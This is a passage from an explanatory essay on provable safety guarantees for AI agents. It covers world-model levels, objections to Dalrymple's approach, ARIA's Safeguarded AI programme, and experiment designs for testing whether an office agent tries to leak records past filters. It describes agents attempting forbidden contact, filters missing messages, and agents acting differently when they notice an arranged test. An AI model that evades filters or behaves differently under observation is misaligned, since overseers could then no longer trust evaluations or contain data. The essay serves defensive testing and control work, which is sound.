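
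| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data and the software |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that people have made |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics |
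| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

The causal models described so far would reach level 3 if experts audited them completely. A developer can mix levels, for instance by using a strict model of a sensor and a looser model of the people nearby.

Critics object that no one can build an adequate model of open human settings. Whether an agent's email does harm depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next. People also change their behaviour once they know that agents are writing to them, and small differences can grow into large ones. If the model leaves out a single reaction, a proof based on it could be worthless. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, since they doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret.

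They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof covering $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. This bound is sound but weak for long tasks. With an error probability of 0.1% per step, it is 99% for ten steps and 37% for a thousand.

They also reply that an AI could threaten humanity only by carrying out complicated plans reliably, which would show that accurate world models are possible. But an AI can find one course of action that works without a model that covers everything that could go wrong, which a guarantee requires. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that no human could audit.

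They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is right, and the same is true of causal models used in testing. But a proof depends on its assumptions much more than a confirmed counterexample does.

Their most practical answer is to let each person in the world model do anything within broad limits, rather than predict what people will do. The VIVAS traffic model let other cars move freely in much the same way. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds whatever people do. For the office agent, this rules out most guarantees about consequences, because a customer might do something harmful with any message. Engineers can still guarantee that no customer record leaves the company's network, because that depends on permissions and connections they can model exactly.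 The symbolic constraints in an SCWM could express the same rule.

Dalrymple founded a programme at ARIA to develop these ideas, and it funded the York driving project. The programme has moved in a similar direction. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Nora Ammann now directs the £59 million programme and Dalrymple advises it. ARIA has dropped its plans to invest in specialised AI systems that would use the programme's tools, and it cancelled a second funding call for applications that combine software with physical systems. Projects from the first call will run to completion.

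In May 2026, ARIA updated the programme's thesis to focus on open-source tools that AI agents can use to produce formally verified software and models, with cybersecurity as the main application. It is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress. The original plan wrongly assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA doesn't say that modelling the physical and social world proved too hard, and energy grids and clinical trials are still among its possible applications. Still, the critics' objection is weakest for verified software, because a program's behaviour follows from its code much more directly than a person's reaction follows from an email.

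### What a tester can do with an agent now

The method already works much as it does for cars when applied to the parts of an agent that engineers built. Engineers can trace every route by which an attempt could lead to a leak, test each permission and connection, and prove that a closed route stays closed. They can also confirm a repair works by making the attempt themselves, without waiting for the agent to try.

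Testers can run controlled experiments on the agent's decisions but have no equations for them. One experiment, based on AISI's incident, could vary four conditions inside a simulated network: internet access, the filters, whether the task is solvable, and whether the instructions forbid contact with outsiders. Two settings for each condition make 16 combinations. With 25 runs of each combination, every condition is present in 200 runs and absent in 200, which gives about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 10%. Measuring whether two conditions interact takes about four times as many runs for the same precision. With more conditions, *t*-way testing would limit the number of combinations, though each would still need repeated runs.

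If the rates were 0.2% and 0.1%, the tester would need about 23,500 runs with each condition and the same number without it. Importance sampling solved this problem for the car, but it isn't reliable here. An agent may notice that someone has arranged a rare combination and respond differently, and weighting the results can't correct for that. Developers would also need to know how often goal conflicts and unsolvable tasks occur in an agent's ordinary work.

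Until engineers have a usable model of the agent's decision, they can assume the worst and set the probability of an attempt to 1. If the office agent's filter misses 2% of forbidden messages and the misses are independent, an agent that tries 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one through, so the filter alone is not enough. Removing the agent's permission to read customer records reduces the probability to zero, provided that the engineers have found every other route to the records.
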